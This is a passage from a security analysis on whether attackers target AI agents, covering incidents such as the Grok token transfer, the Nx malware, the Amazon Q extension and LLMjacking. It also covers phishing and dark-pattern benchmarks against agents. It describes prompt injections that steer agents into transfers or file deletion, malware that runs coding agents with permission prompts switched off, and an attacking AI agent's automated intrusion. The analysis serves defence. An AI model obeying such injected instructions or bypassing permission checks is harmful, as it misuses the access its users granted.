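In the first, an attacker took about $150,000 in tokens through Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes the attack. Grok had a wallet connected to Bankrbot, a bot that can make transfers. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership pass that gave Grok more permissions, then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. The decoded text was an instruction to transfer three billion tokens. Grok passed it to Bankrbot, which made the transfer. The attacker did not need to steal a key, because Bankrbot was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

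The second case may not have been an attack. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320. Its operator put the loss at about $450,000 and reported it as an error. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists press reports that give $442,000 and $250,000. The figures probably differ because a large holding of an obscure token is worth much less when it has to be sold. A limit on transfer size would have prevented nearly all of this loss, and a list of permitted recipients would have blocked the transfers in both cases.

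Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate. They also come from a part of finance where balances are public, payments are final and people experiment freely, so they are weak evidence about agents that pay with company cards.

### One forged invoice

Suppose the accounts agent receives an invoice for $8,400 that names a real supplier but lists the attacker's bank details. The amount is under the $10,000 limit, so the agent can pay the invoice with its current payment key.

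If the agent paid by card instead, the attacker would need an account that accepts cards. The attacker would have to pass a payment company's checks to get one, then wait for the money while the victim could still dispute the charge. The attacker couldn't charge a token that works only at the real supplier. But if the agent can request its own tokens, it may well request one for whoever sent the invoice.

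AP2 is designed for shop checkouts, so the supplier would have to send its invoice as a signed checkout. The attacker couldn't forge the supplier's signature, but could sign as a company with a similar name. The payment would fail if the finance department's open mandate lists permitted payees, but succeed if the mandate contains only the $10,000 ceiling. If an employee approves each payment, the outcome depends on whether they notice the different name. With a cryptocurrency wallet, the employee may see only a long address.

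A list of approved payees protects against fraud only if changes to the list are well controlled. Supplier records have to be updated when suppliers change banks, and an agent that can make those updates can be tricked into adding an attacker's account before the invoice arrives. The list also doesn't stop a real supplier from overcharging.

Who bears the loss depends mostly on rules written before agents existed. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. That limit applies when a thief copies the card number, but a payment by the company's own agent is harder to call unauthorised, because the company gave the agent the power to pay. For business bank transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the US states have adopted, usually leaves the loss with the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. A request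 with a valid payment key would probably meet that test. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, but the rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities. If the agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, there is no bank to ask for a refund.

AP2 does not settle the question either. Its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, but the specification leaves disputes to others. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unofficial summary, quotes an earlier version under which liability was meant to fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if one of its important decisions was wrong. Aviv and colleagues point out gaps in the evidence, such as a marketplace whose single identity hides the seller who set the terms. In the case of the forged invoice, the evidence might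 even count against the company when it asked for its money back. If an employee had approved the payment in good faith, the other side would hold a signed record of the company's consent.

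## Are attackers already going after agents and the systems that hold their keys?

Yes, and on a large scale, but mostly without fooling an agent. In the incidents with known causes, the thieves generally took credentials from a server, a software package or a leaked file. How far this supports the argument about agents depends on the incident, because news about "AI attacks" mixes three situations:

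- An attacker uses AI as a tool, for instance to scan thousands of servers. The victim may not use AI at all.
- An attacker breaks into an AI system for the credentials it stores.
- An outsider steers a working agent into misusing its own access.

Break-ins to steal stored credentials are evidence that AI systems hold something worth taking. Attacks that steer an agent suggest that agents are easy to deceive. Attackers' AI tools make everyone easier to attack, so they don't by themselves make agents better targets than employees.

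### Malware that ran its victims' agents

On 26 August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, on npm. When a developer installed one, a script collected GitHub and npm tokens, keys for logging in to remote servers, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the agent with permission prompts switched off and a plain-English instruction to search the disk for wallets and other secrets and list their locations. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The attack is known as "s1ngularity" because the repositories' names began with that word.

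This was steering of a sort, since the attackers wanted the agents to follow a stranger's instructions. But the attackers' script was already running with the developer's permissions, so the agent couldn't open anything that the script couldn't. The agent made the search more flexible, because a language model may recognise a password in a file of old meeting notes, while an ordinary infostealer looks in a fixed list of places. The Nx attack is weak evidence that agents are a preferred target, because the script collected the tokens whether or not it found an agent.

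A criminal group called TeamPCP has since added a way to steer coding assistants to its malware. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports Google's finding that a credential stealer the group has used since April 2026 poisons the assistants' workspaces. The group's previous stealer didn't do this. TeamPCP sells what it steals or shares it with ransomware and extortion gangs.

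### Tokens from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft sells to other businesses. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for those accounts. From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

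In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the theft, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the intruder took the customer records mainly to find more credentials. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a sensible place to look because people paste passwords into them when they ask for help.

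Drift's tokens were valuable because of their effective access, as the argument predicts. But the intruder did not need to deceive the chat agent, and any other program that held the same tokens would have been just as useful to the intruder. Salesloft later traced the intrusion to its GitHub account.

The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruder could not have used those tokens to reach other accounts at the same companies. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token for Salesforce, which closed that route for all customers at once.

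### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into an AI gateway running the open-source software LiteLLM and into two other kinds of AI system. It warned that such systems concentrate credentials, data access and the power to run code.

Attackers have twice reached LiteLLM's users by tampering with the software. In March 2026 they published malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the campaign was later linked to TeamPCP and that Australian police have charged two alleged members. The damage was still emerging five months later, when TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* described a leak involving more than 2,500 organisations.

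The second attack came through an internal tool that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. In May, the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the tool's master key. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The attacker then got past several other controls and published a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that this version also installed a backdoor.

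This may be the clearest real case of an agent system whose effective access far exceeded its rank. An internal tool held a token that could change software used by thousands of other companies. But the attacker got in through an ordinary failure, a leaked key that still worked five months later. GitGuardian found the same failure in many old leaks.

The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. When Martin wrote, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. But about four and a half hours after the upload, someone was using stolen credentials to check which AI models the victims' AWS accounts could run.

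### The autumn 2026 break-ins

That October, at least nine companies that provide tools or hosting for AI developers disclosed security incidents. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), written for Wiz, lists them. They include Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, the hosting companies Railway and Zeabur, and the coding tools OpenCode and Warp. Zeabur is shutting down because of its incident. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted twenty more related disclosures (*Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, 2026).

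Customers store environment variables on such platforms so that their programs can log in to other services. According to Read and McCarthy, all the public reports describe intruders hunting for these variables, especially ones that give access to AI models. This is much better evidence of targeting than the theft of agent files by infostealers, which also copy gaming passwords.

Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed access to credentials, Railway blamed its build systems, Warp pointed to an outside supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. None of the companies said an agent had been deceived. Most of the investigations were unfinished when Read and McCarthy wrote, so some of these explanations may change.

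The attackers often used AI themselves. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm". Many attackers that autumn used ARTEX, an open-source program that uses language models to plan and carry out intrusions. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says some intrusions went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating these attacks as one campaign, because many unrelated people use ARTEX and its copies.

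In one campaign they tracked, the attacker reached more than a dozen organisations without an agent to deceive. At one victim, the attacker logged in to the company's code repositories with stolen credentials. The company's build system had access to its cloud account, so the attacker added code that made the build system reveal its secrets. At the same time, the attacker used a stolen service account token to collect every other such token on the same machine. One of these gave access to a deployment tool's secrets, which led to full control of the server cluster.

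The build system was a confused deputy, as an agent might have been. Similarly, the FBI describes an ARTEX attack involving ConnectWise's cloud backup service that exposed the systems of more than 2,250 customers. A backup service needs access to whatever it backs up, so it attracts attackers for the same reason an agent might. These cases support the premise about effective access, but they also show that attackers have many targets besides agents.

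### What attackers' own notes say about keys

Amazon runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, some of them imitated services for running language models, and attackers' agents connected to them, treating them as free models. The agents therefore sent Amazon everything a model needs to continue a task, including their instructions, tool-use history and findings so far. Amazon published the results on 13 November, and Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) gives a detailed summary.

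In one campaign, the agents searched the internet for LiteLLM, Dify (a tool for building AI applications) and similar software, extracted the model providers' keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. They graded each find:

| Grade | What the agent had found |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A lead |
| 2 | A key that made a working request |
| 3 | A measurable payoff, such as readable data or a balance to spend |

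The agents also gave little value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, which other thieves had probably already used. Records of attackers' choices are rare, and this one fits Herley's model well because the agents ranked keys by what they could gain from each.

Their methods were mostly ordinary. Amazon lists unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages without a login, and LiteLLM's default master key, which some owners had never changed. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the evidence comes from decoys, so we can learn little from it about victims. The agents' records described work against hundreds of targets, but we can't tell from them how many of those targets lost anything.

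### Running models at someone else's expense

Much of this theft was for LLMjacking, running AI models on someone else's account with stolen keys. The practice predates the 2026 wave. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes an early case in which the security company Permiso exposed a key to an AWS account as bait, and thieves used it to run chatbots for sexual roleplay. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that a thief can also sell access to the models while the account's owner pays.

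Read and McCarthy followed one stolen company key from theft to misuse. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tried to use Claude Fable 5.1 through Amazon's model service, failed, and then got a reply from Opus 5.5. For the next few days, the key was used for only a few requests, at the same times as a second stolen key, probably to check that both still worked. On the fourth day, someone tested which models the key could run and then made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, or more than seven a second. About 90% succeeded before the key stopped working for the thief.

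The quiet days look like a dealer holding stock until a buyer appeared, though one group could have done everything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports underground trade in AI credentials and victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, summarises a study of 16 criminal forums by the security company Bitsight. One reseller offered GLM, a Chinese model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 5% of the official price of $1.12. A discount that large suggests someone else may be paying for the computing, although GLM's weights are public, so the reseller could be running the model itself.

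LLMjacking avoids much of the difficulty of cashing out that Herley described, because the thief can use a stolen model key immediately or sell access by the token. So even a key of modest value is worth stealing if the theft is automated.

Attackers also need models for their own agents. In the campaign Amazon observed, the attackers used stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. Bitsight found a seller advertising MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool into which the buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, so that the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Bitsight couldn't verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Demand for stolen model access also comes from distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. OpenCode and another coding tool, CommandCode, blamed distillation for their break-ins.

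The accounts agent's language model key is therefore worth stealing even if the agent can't pay invoices. The thief wants to spend the company's AI budget, which has little to do with the agent's authority over suppliers or contracts. A chatbot with no tools would be an equally good target if its key had the same spending limit. LLMjacking is evidence that attackers look for stored keys, but not that they look for agents to deceive.

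Some attackers wanted cryptocurrency rather than access to models. Someone allegedly took about $371,000 of it using keys stored at Railway, though Read and McCarthy know of this only from social media. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes an intruder who took over a LiteLLM gateway that could run Amazon's hosted models and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Access to those models would probably have sold for more, so the intruder either didn't notice it or stuck to a kind of attack they already knew.

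### Ten seconds from theft to use

A honeypot is a decoy with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to exploit it is almost certainly an intruder. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes honeypots that offered canary credentials, which are fake credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Over six days from 29 August 2026, machines at six internet addresses took 52 or 53 of them (the post gives both figures). The thief's program looked for AWS keys and for the configuration files of several AI tools, including Claude and the code editor Cursor.

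On the first day, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of AWS credentials and within ten seconds was trying to run Amazon's cheapest text model with them. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels did the same with one credential, also after ten seconds. The post reports that delay only for these two cases, so it may not apply to all 53. Every request to a model failed because the fake accounts had no permissions.

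The thief chose Amazon's weakest model, which suggests a test rather than a need for good output. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief might have wanted to resell the keys, use them directly or find out what else they opened. Such keys also seem to interest other kinds of criminals. A different thief checked whether stolen credentials could send email and text messages, which would be useful for spam.

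Earlier thieves seem to have been slower, but the available figures don't show by how much. In a test by Entro Labs reported by GBHackers (2025), attackers began probing AWS keys an average of 17 minutes after the researchers posted them on public sites. Those 17 minutes include the time attackers took to find the keys, whereas the ten seconds were counted from when the thief already had them.

Other decoys imitate the tool servers that agents connect to. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises one that researchers left open without a password between May and July 2026:

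| What the visitors did | Number of sources |
| --- | --- |
| Reached the server | About 1,000 |
| Communicated in the Model Context Protocol | 596 |
| Actively exploited it | 24 |
| Hunted for credentials | 19 |
| Tried to break out of the decoy's container | 4 |

Only about 2.4% of visitors attacked, but most of those who did were after credentials. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, though with so few attackers, one busy intruder could account for much of that increase.

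In December, AWS described an attack on a similar decoy. According to Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, the attacker was an AI agent that carried out 94 actions with almost no human help. It read the descriptions of the server's tools and within 348 milliseconds picked out the one that returned cloud credentials. It tested those credentials within ten seconds, then set up ways to keep its access and mapped the fake cloud account.

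In this case, an attacker used AI to go after stored keys. It is weaker evidence of what attackers prefer, because AWS had made a tool for fetching credentials available to the intruder. AWS also reported that attacks on AI software had risen by about 800%. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) gives the period as six months. The number of attackers may have grown much less, because automated tools let one person make far more attempts than before.

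Some intruders look specifically for AI systems. In a case investigated by the cloud security company Sysdig, intruders searched a victim's storage for folders named after common AI tools. The target was a real system, not a honeypot set up to attract attackers.

### Agents that outsiders tried to steer

Real cases of steering are harder to find. Apart from Nx and the theft through Grok, one of the clearest is the attack on Amazon Q in July 2025. Someone slipped an instruction into the coding agent's code editor extension, and Amazon distributed it to users. The instruction, preserved in PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, was to delete the user's files, then find the user's stored AWS logins and use them to delete cloud resources. The attacker would not have needed to see the logins. Amazon said a syntax error kept the instruction from running.

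The security company Sekoia ran a decoy server with Flowise, a tool for building agents. An intruder stole the server's credentials and also tried to misuse its agent. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoys recorded prompt injection alongside credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. Some of the injection was blind, meaning the attackers sent instructions without knowing what would read them.

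The main incidents can be sorted as follows.

| Incident | AI as the attacker's tool | AI system attacked for stored keys | Working agent steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | No | No | Attempted |
| Nx, August 2025 | Yes, the victims' own agents | No, the keys were on developers' computers | Yes, by malware already on the computer |
| Drift, August 2025 | Not known | Yes | No |
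| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Not known | Yes, through a poisoned package | Not known |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Not known | Yes | No |
| AI developer platforms, autumn 2026 | Yes, in several cases | Yes | Not in the causes disclosed so far |
| ConnectWise backup, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Sekoia's decoy | Not known | Yes | Attempted |

Attackers clearly steal stored keys far more often than they trick agents, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks because key theft is easier to detect. A company that suffers LLMjacking eventually gets an enormous bill. If a stranger's email persuades an agent to forward a contract, the company may see only a normal message from a normal account. The decoys have a similar bias, since a fake gateway attracts people who steal from gateways but has no mailbox or suppliers, so it won't receive the forged invoices that attackers might send to a real company's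 agent.

Attackers may also have had little reason to try anything harder. As long as thousands of gateways and configuration files expose working keys, a thief gains little by learning to write persuasive emails to agents. Steering agents might become more common if companies secured the keys, although better models would make it harder to do. On the forums Bitsight studied, mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67% between February and August 2026, which is a sign of interest, though criminals discuss many attacks they never carry out.

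### How this compares with other breaches

In the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, 31% of breaches started with a software vulnerability and 13% with the abuse of credentials. Credentials held by agents can account for only part of that 13%, so their abuse started at most a modest share of breaches in the period covered.

The figures record how a breach started, so they leave out much of what thieves do with credentials. If an intruder enters an AI application through a known flaw and then copies all its keys, the breach is counted as starting with a vulnerability. The figures also depend on which cases are included. Rapid7's share for valid accounts with no second login factor was more than three times Verizon's share for credential abuse, but the two companies count different incidents and define their categories differently.

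Verizon's data also ends in October 2025, so it includes Nx and Drift but not the two LiteLLM attacks, the release of ARTEX or any of the autumn 2026 wave. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests for help to Wiz's incident response team have since tripled. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the common signs of an AI-driven attack. Verizon's next report may therefore look quite different.

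Even a large increase wouldn't show that attackers prefer agents, because companies are also using many more of them. If agents held 5% of a company's credentials and accounted for 5% of its stolen ones, thieves would be targeting them no more than other credential holders. Wiz's count of disclosures doesn't show whether attackers prefer agents, because it leaves out how many similar companies escaped and how often the same attackers broke into businesses with no connection to AI. They did attack such businesses, including banks, hospitals, manufacturers and law firms, according to the FBI's list of sectors hit with ARTEX.

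Pogorelec describes one campaign, FakeGit, in which criminals set up about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them, or roughly one in ten, posed as skills or tool servers for AI agents. The criminals put a good deal of effort into targeting people who use agents, but aimed most of the repositories at other targets.

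## Are agents weaker insiders than employees and service accounts?

Agents are probably weaker insiders than employees and service accounts in some respects, but nobody has collected the data to rank all three. An insider is a person or program that already has legitimate access, such as an agent that pays a company's invoices, the clerk who used to pay them, or the service account that runs the nightly backup. An attacker who wants the company's money can target any of them, so whether attackers will prefer agents depends on how agents compare with the other two.

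### Who makes the claim

Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, signed by Wendi Whitmore, the security company's chief security intelligence officer, describes an agent as a potent insider threat. It predicts that in 2026 attackers will "no longer make humans their primary target", because an agent runs all the time, has its company's implicit trust and, "if improperly configured", can hold privileged access to critical systems. Albanese's (2025) summary on the Palo Alto Networks blog, *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI*, omits the condition about configuration and calls agents "the most valuable target". With 2026 nearly over, the known incidents don't support the prediction, since attackers mostly took keys from AI systems without deceiving an agent.

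Albanese also writes that autonomous agents outnumber people by 82 to 1. The post links to a press release from the identity security company CyberArk, but the ratio in that release is for machine identities, which include ordinary service accounts. Palo Alto Networks had agreed to buy CyberArk that July.

Many of the claim's other supporters also sell a remedy. Three identity vendors, Aembit, Token Security and Strata Identity, each commissioned a survey about agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Their customers' problems may well be real, but most of the survey figures are respondents' opinions.

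Most companies don't seem to think of agents as insiders. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), only 19% of organisations class AI agents as equivalent to human insiders. For that report, the Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one serious insider incident. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, presents the 19% as a gap in companies' defences, but the figure measures how companies classify agents, not how dangerous agents are. Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* reports a figure of 45%, but that survey asked whether AI copilots and generative AI tools were an insider risk. A company could easily answer yes to that question and no to DTEX's.

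"Weakest insider" is too vague to test, but insiders can be compared on four things that are easier to measure: how much access they have, how easy they are to deceive, how soon the company notices misuse, and how quickly it can stop the misuse and repair the damage.

### More access than anyone uses

Employees have far more access than they use. Cyera, a data security company, and Oso, which sells authorisation software, examined 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers over 90 days. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) reports that workers used under 4% of them. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains the number differently. It reports that in most applications, 96 of every 100 workers did nothing and the other four used 17% of their permissions, which would mean workers used less than 1% of what they had. Even this may understate how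 much access goes unused, because Oso counts a permission as used if someone opens one record out of 500.

Cyera argues that people's habits have kept these unused permissions mostly harmless, and that an agent with the same permissions wouldn't have those habits. Neither company reports separate figures for agents, so this is a prediction. The prediction is reasonable for an agent that makes mistakes or follows a stranger's instructions. It doesn't apply to stolen passwords, because a thief who logs in as an employee can also use all the permissions the employee never used.

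Agents often get their access from people or older software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by Aembit, in which 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. According to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), the same survey found that 43% of organisations use shared or generic service accounts for agents and 31% sometimes let agents operate under a person's identity.

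An agent that uses one employee's account has the same access as that employee, and an agent that does the work of several people has more. Many finance departments have one person enter an invoice and another approve the payment, so that a fraudster has to fool both. If one agent does both jobs, the fraudster has to fool only that agent.

Other agents have access that nobody has reviewed, because nobody knows the agents exist. A January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey with 418 responses found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The figure counts companies with at least one unknown agent, so it doesn't measure what share of agents are unknown.

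Service accounts have too much access as well. Tenable's *Cloud AI Research Report 2026 Governance vs Innovation* (2026) reports that 52% of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. But Information Security Buzz quotes a Tenable marketing manager who gives 52% as the share of organisations with at least one such non-human identity, which would be much less alarming. Neither version separates agents from service accounts. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) looked at a narrower group and found that 18% of organisations have over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services can take on.

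Add-ons can also lead an agent to do more than its task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) identified about 6,600 skills that do this, mostly because of their plain-language instructions, which a review of the code alone would miss.

In principle, though, a company can restrict an agent more tightly than a person. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each one and work out which permissions it needs. The clerk has the payment login all day, but the agent could have it only while it pays an approved invoice. The paper's tests suggest this is feasible, but few companies seem close to it. Only 22% of respondents to Aembit's survey said their organisations apply access rules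 to agents very consistently.

### How often employees click

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, provides a good human baseline. It analyses ten fake phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received about one a month for eight months, and clicking the link counted as a failure.

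Only 1.8% of recipients clicked a link in a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked one in a message about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, and the trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

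The average failure rate across all the emails was about 12.7%. If employees had independently had a 12.7% chance of clicking on each email, about 66% of them would have clicked at least once in eight months. The real figure was somewhat lower, probably because some people are more careful than others, but attackers clearly benefit from targeting staff repeatedly.

The earlier calculation gave an attack on an administrator a 2% chance of success and an attack on an agent 5%. If the other invented numbers stay the same, the administrator becomes the better target per attempt once their 2% rises above about 5.2%. Eight of the hospital's ten emails had click rates above that. But a click is only the first step towards a stolen password, and administrators may be warier than hospital staff in general. The agent would also still be the better target per dollar spent.

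The human baseline may already be out of date. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people rated emails for suspiciousness without knowing that the study was about phishing. People who saw real phishing emails rated them clearly more suspicious than harmless ones, but those who saw personalised phishing written by a language model rated it slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails. The hospital's emails dated from 2023 and went to thousands of people at a time, so employees might do worse against personalised messages like these.

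### Why an agent's rate and a person's rate don't compare

The same agent can look nearly perfect or nearly helpless, depending on the emails. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested six agents on phishing emails from old public collections. The agents caught every one and complied with none. The researchers then had language models write new emails to suit each agent's weaknesses, in a loop:

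1. One model revises the instructions for writing phishing emails.
2. A second model writes emails from those instructions, and a judge rejects the revision if they look unrealistic.
3. The target agent handles a fresh batch that includes harmless emails.
4. The program keeps the revision only if the agent does worse than before.

"Worse" means a higher score on

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

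Here D is the share of phishing emails that the agent reported, archived or otherwise avoided, C is the share it complied with, and F₁ is a measure of accuracy that also falls when the agent treats harmless mail as phishing. Tailoring raised the score of one agent, running on Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.12 to 0.95. The first and last terms can add up to at most 0.7, so the agent must have complied with at least about five in six of the emails. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were much more resistant. In a test of nine agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

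This is one of the few measurements of phishing in the strict sense, because the researchers excluded fake system messages and commands to ignore earlier instructions. It has no human equivalent, because researchers can't tune emails to a particular employee by erasing the employee's memory after each failed email and trying again. Attackers can't either, which gives employees an advantage over agents.

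*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of about 9% to 20%, taken from other researchers' controlled phishing simulations, with a rate of over 97% for email agents. This comparison can mislead because the agents' figure comes from configurations optimised to make them fail. Comparing the hospital's vacation email with Tan and colleagues' old emails would reverse the result, giving failure rates of 30.8% for people and zero for agents.

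Tests also differ in what they count as failure. Ho and colleagues counted a click as a failure, whereas Pinchy, Varonis' test agent, failed by sending out working passwords. False alarms also matter, and *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that 100 people who judged a set of conversations identified 73.5% of the scams but recognised only 49.5% of the harmless ones as safe.

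### The same tricks on people and agents

Two studies come closest to a fair comparison because they tested people and agents on the same deceptive web pages. The pages used dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for extra insurance. This is manipulation by a shop rather than phishing.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 tasks on artificial sites and 100 collected from real ones. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added dark patterns to 55 live shopping sites and tested 29 people, most of whom didn't realise that the researchers had changed anything. The figures below are the shares of tricks that worked. Those for *DECEPTICON* come from the artificial sites.

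| Who did the task | *DECEPTICON* | *SusBench* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% or 37.6%, depending on the software around it |

The two studies' results for people are very similar, but their results for the same models differ by a factor of about two. Cuvin and colleagues concluded that agents are much easier to manipulate than people, while Guo and colleagues found no detectable difference.

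The disagreement is especially large for signs of popularity, such as fake reviews, which fooled GPT-5 in 88.6% of cases in the first study and 6.7% in the second. One possible reason is that Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's results to make the artificial tricks harder, which could have made them especially effective against agents. But the agents also did much worse than people on the real sites, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different software to connect the models to the browser. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and those that reasoned longer were more susceptible.

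### Knowing what is normal

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that current language models are "far more gullible than people". Its example is a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker knows what customers normally ask for, and can check with the manager when something feels wrong. A model has less sense of the situation and tends to decide for itself instead of asking. Some of the evidence on scam websites fits this argument, since many of the deceived agents had named a specific risk before they paid.

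People's sense of what is normal also fails. The same essay describes a man who called fast-food restaurants posing as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their staff. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Neither prediction is backed by a test of people and agents on the same requests.

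OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will inevitably mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits the way language models are built. The objection is right about the invoice, whose hidden text the clerk would never see. It matters less for Priya's email, which asks the agent and the clerk for the same contract. The agent can therefore fall for deceptions like Priya's email, which also work on people, and for attacks that don't work on people. It is, however, better than many people at spotting a fake login page.

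A service account runs fixed code, so nobody can talk it into sending a contract. But anyone who steals its key can use the account, and an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in the code.

### Whose name is in the log

If the accounts agent uses the clerk's login, the payment system logs everything the agent does under the clerk's name. If it uses a service account shared by several programs, the system logs only that account's name. In either case, an investigator can't tell from the log alone whether the agent made a payment.

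This problem seems common, though its extent is uncertain. The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) is based on a figure of 68%. Security Point Break gives the wording as "cannot very clearly distinguish", so the 68% may include organisations that can usually tell the two apart. In DTEX's report, nearly half of organisations could see little or nothing of what their agents did. A survey that Strata Identity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

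None of these surveys measured how long a company takes to notice that someone has misused an agent. For insiders in general, DTEX puts the average time to contain an incident at 67 days, down from 86 in 2023. That average covers careless, malicious and deceived employees, and there is no equivalent figure for agents or service accounts.

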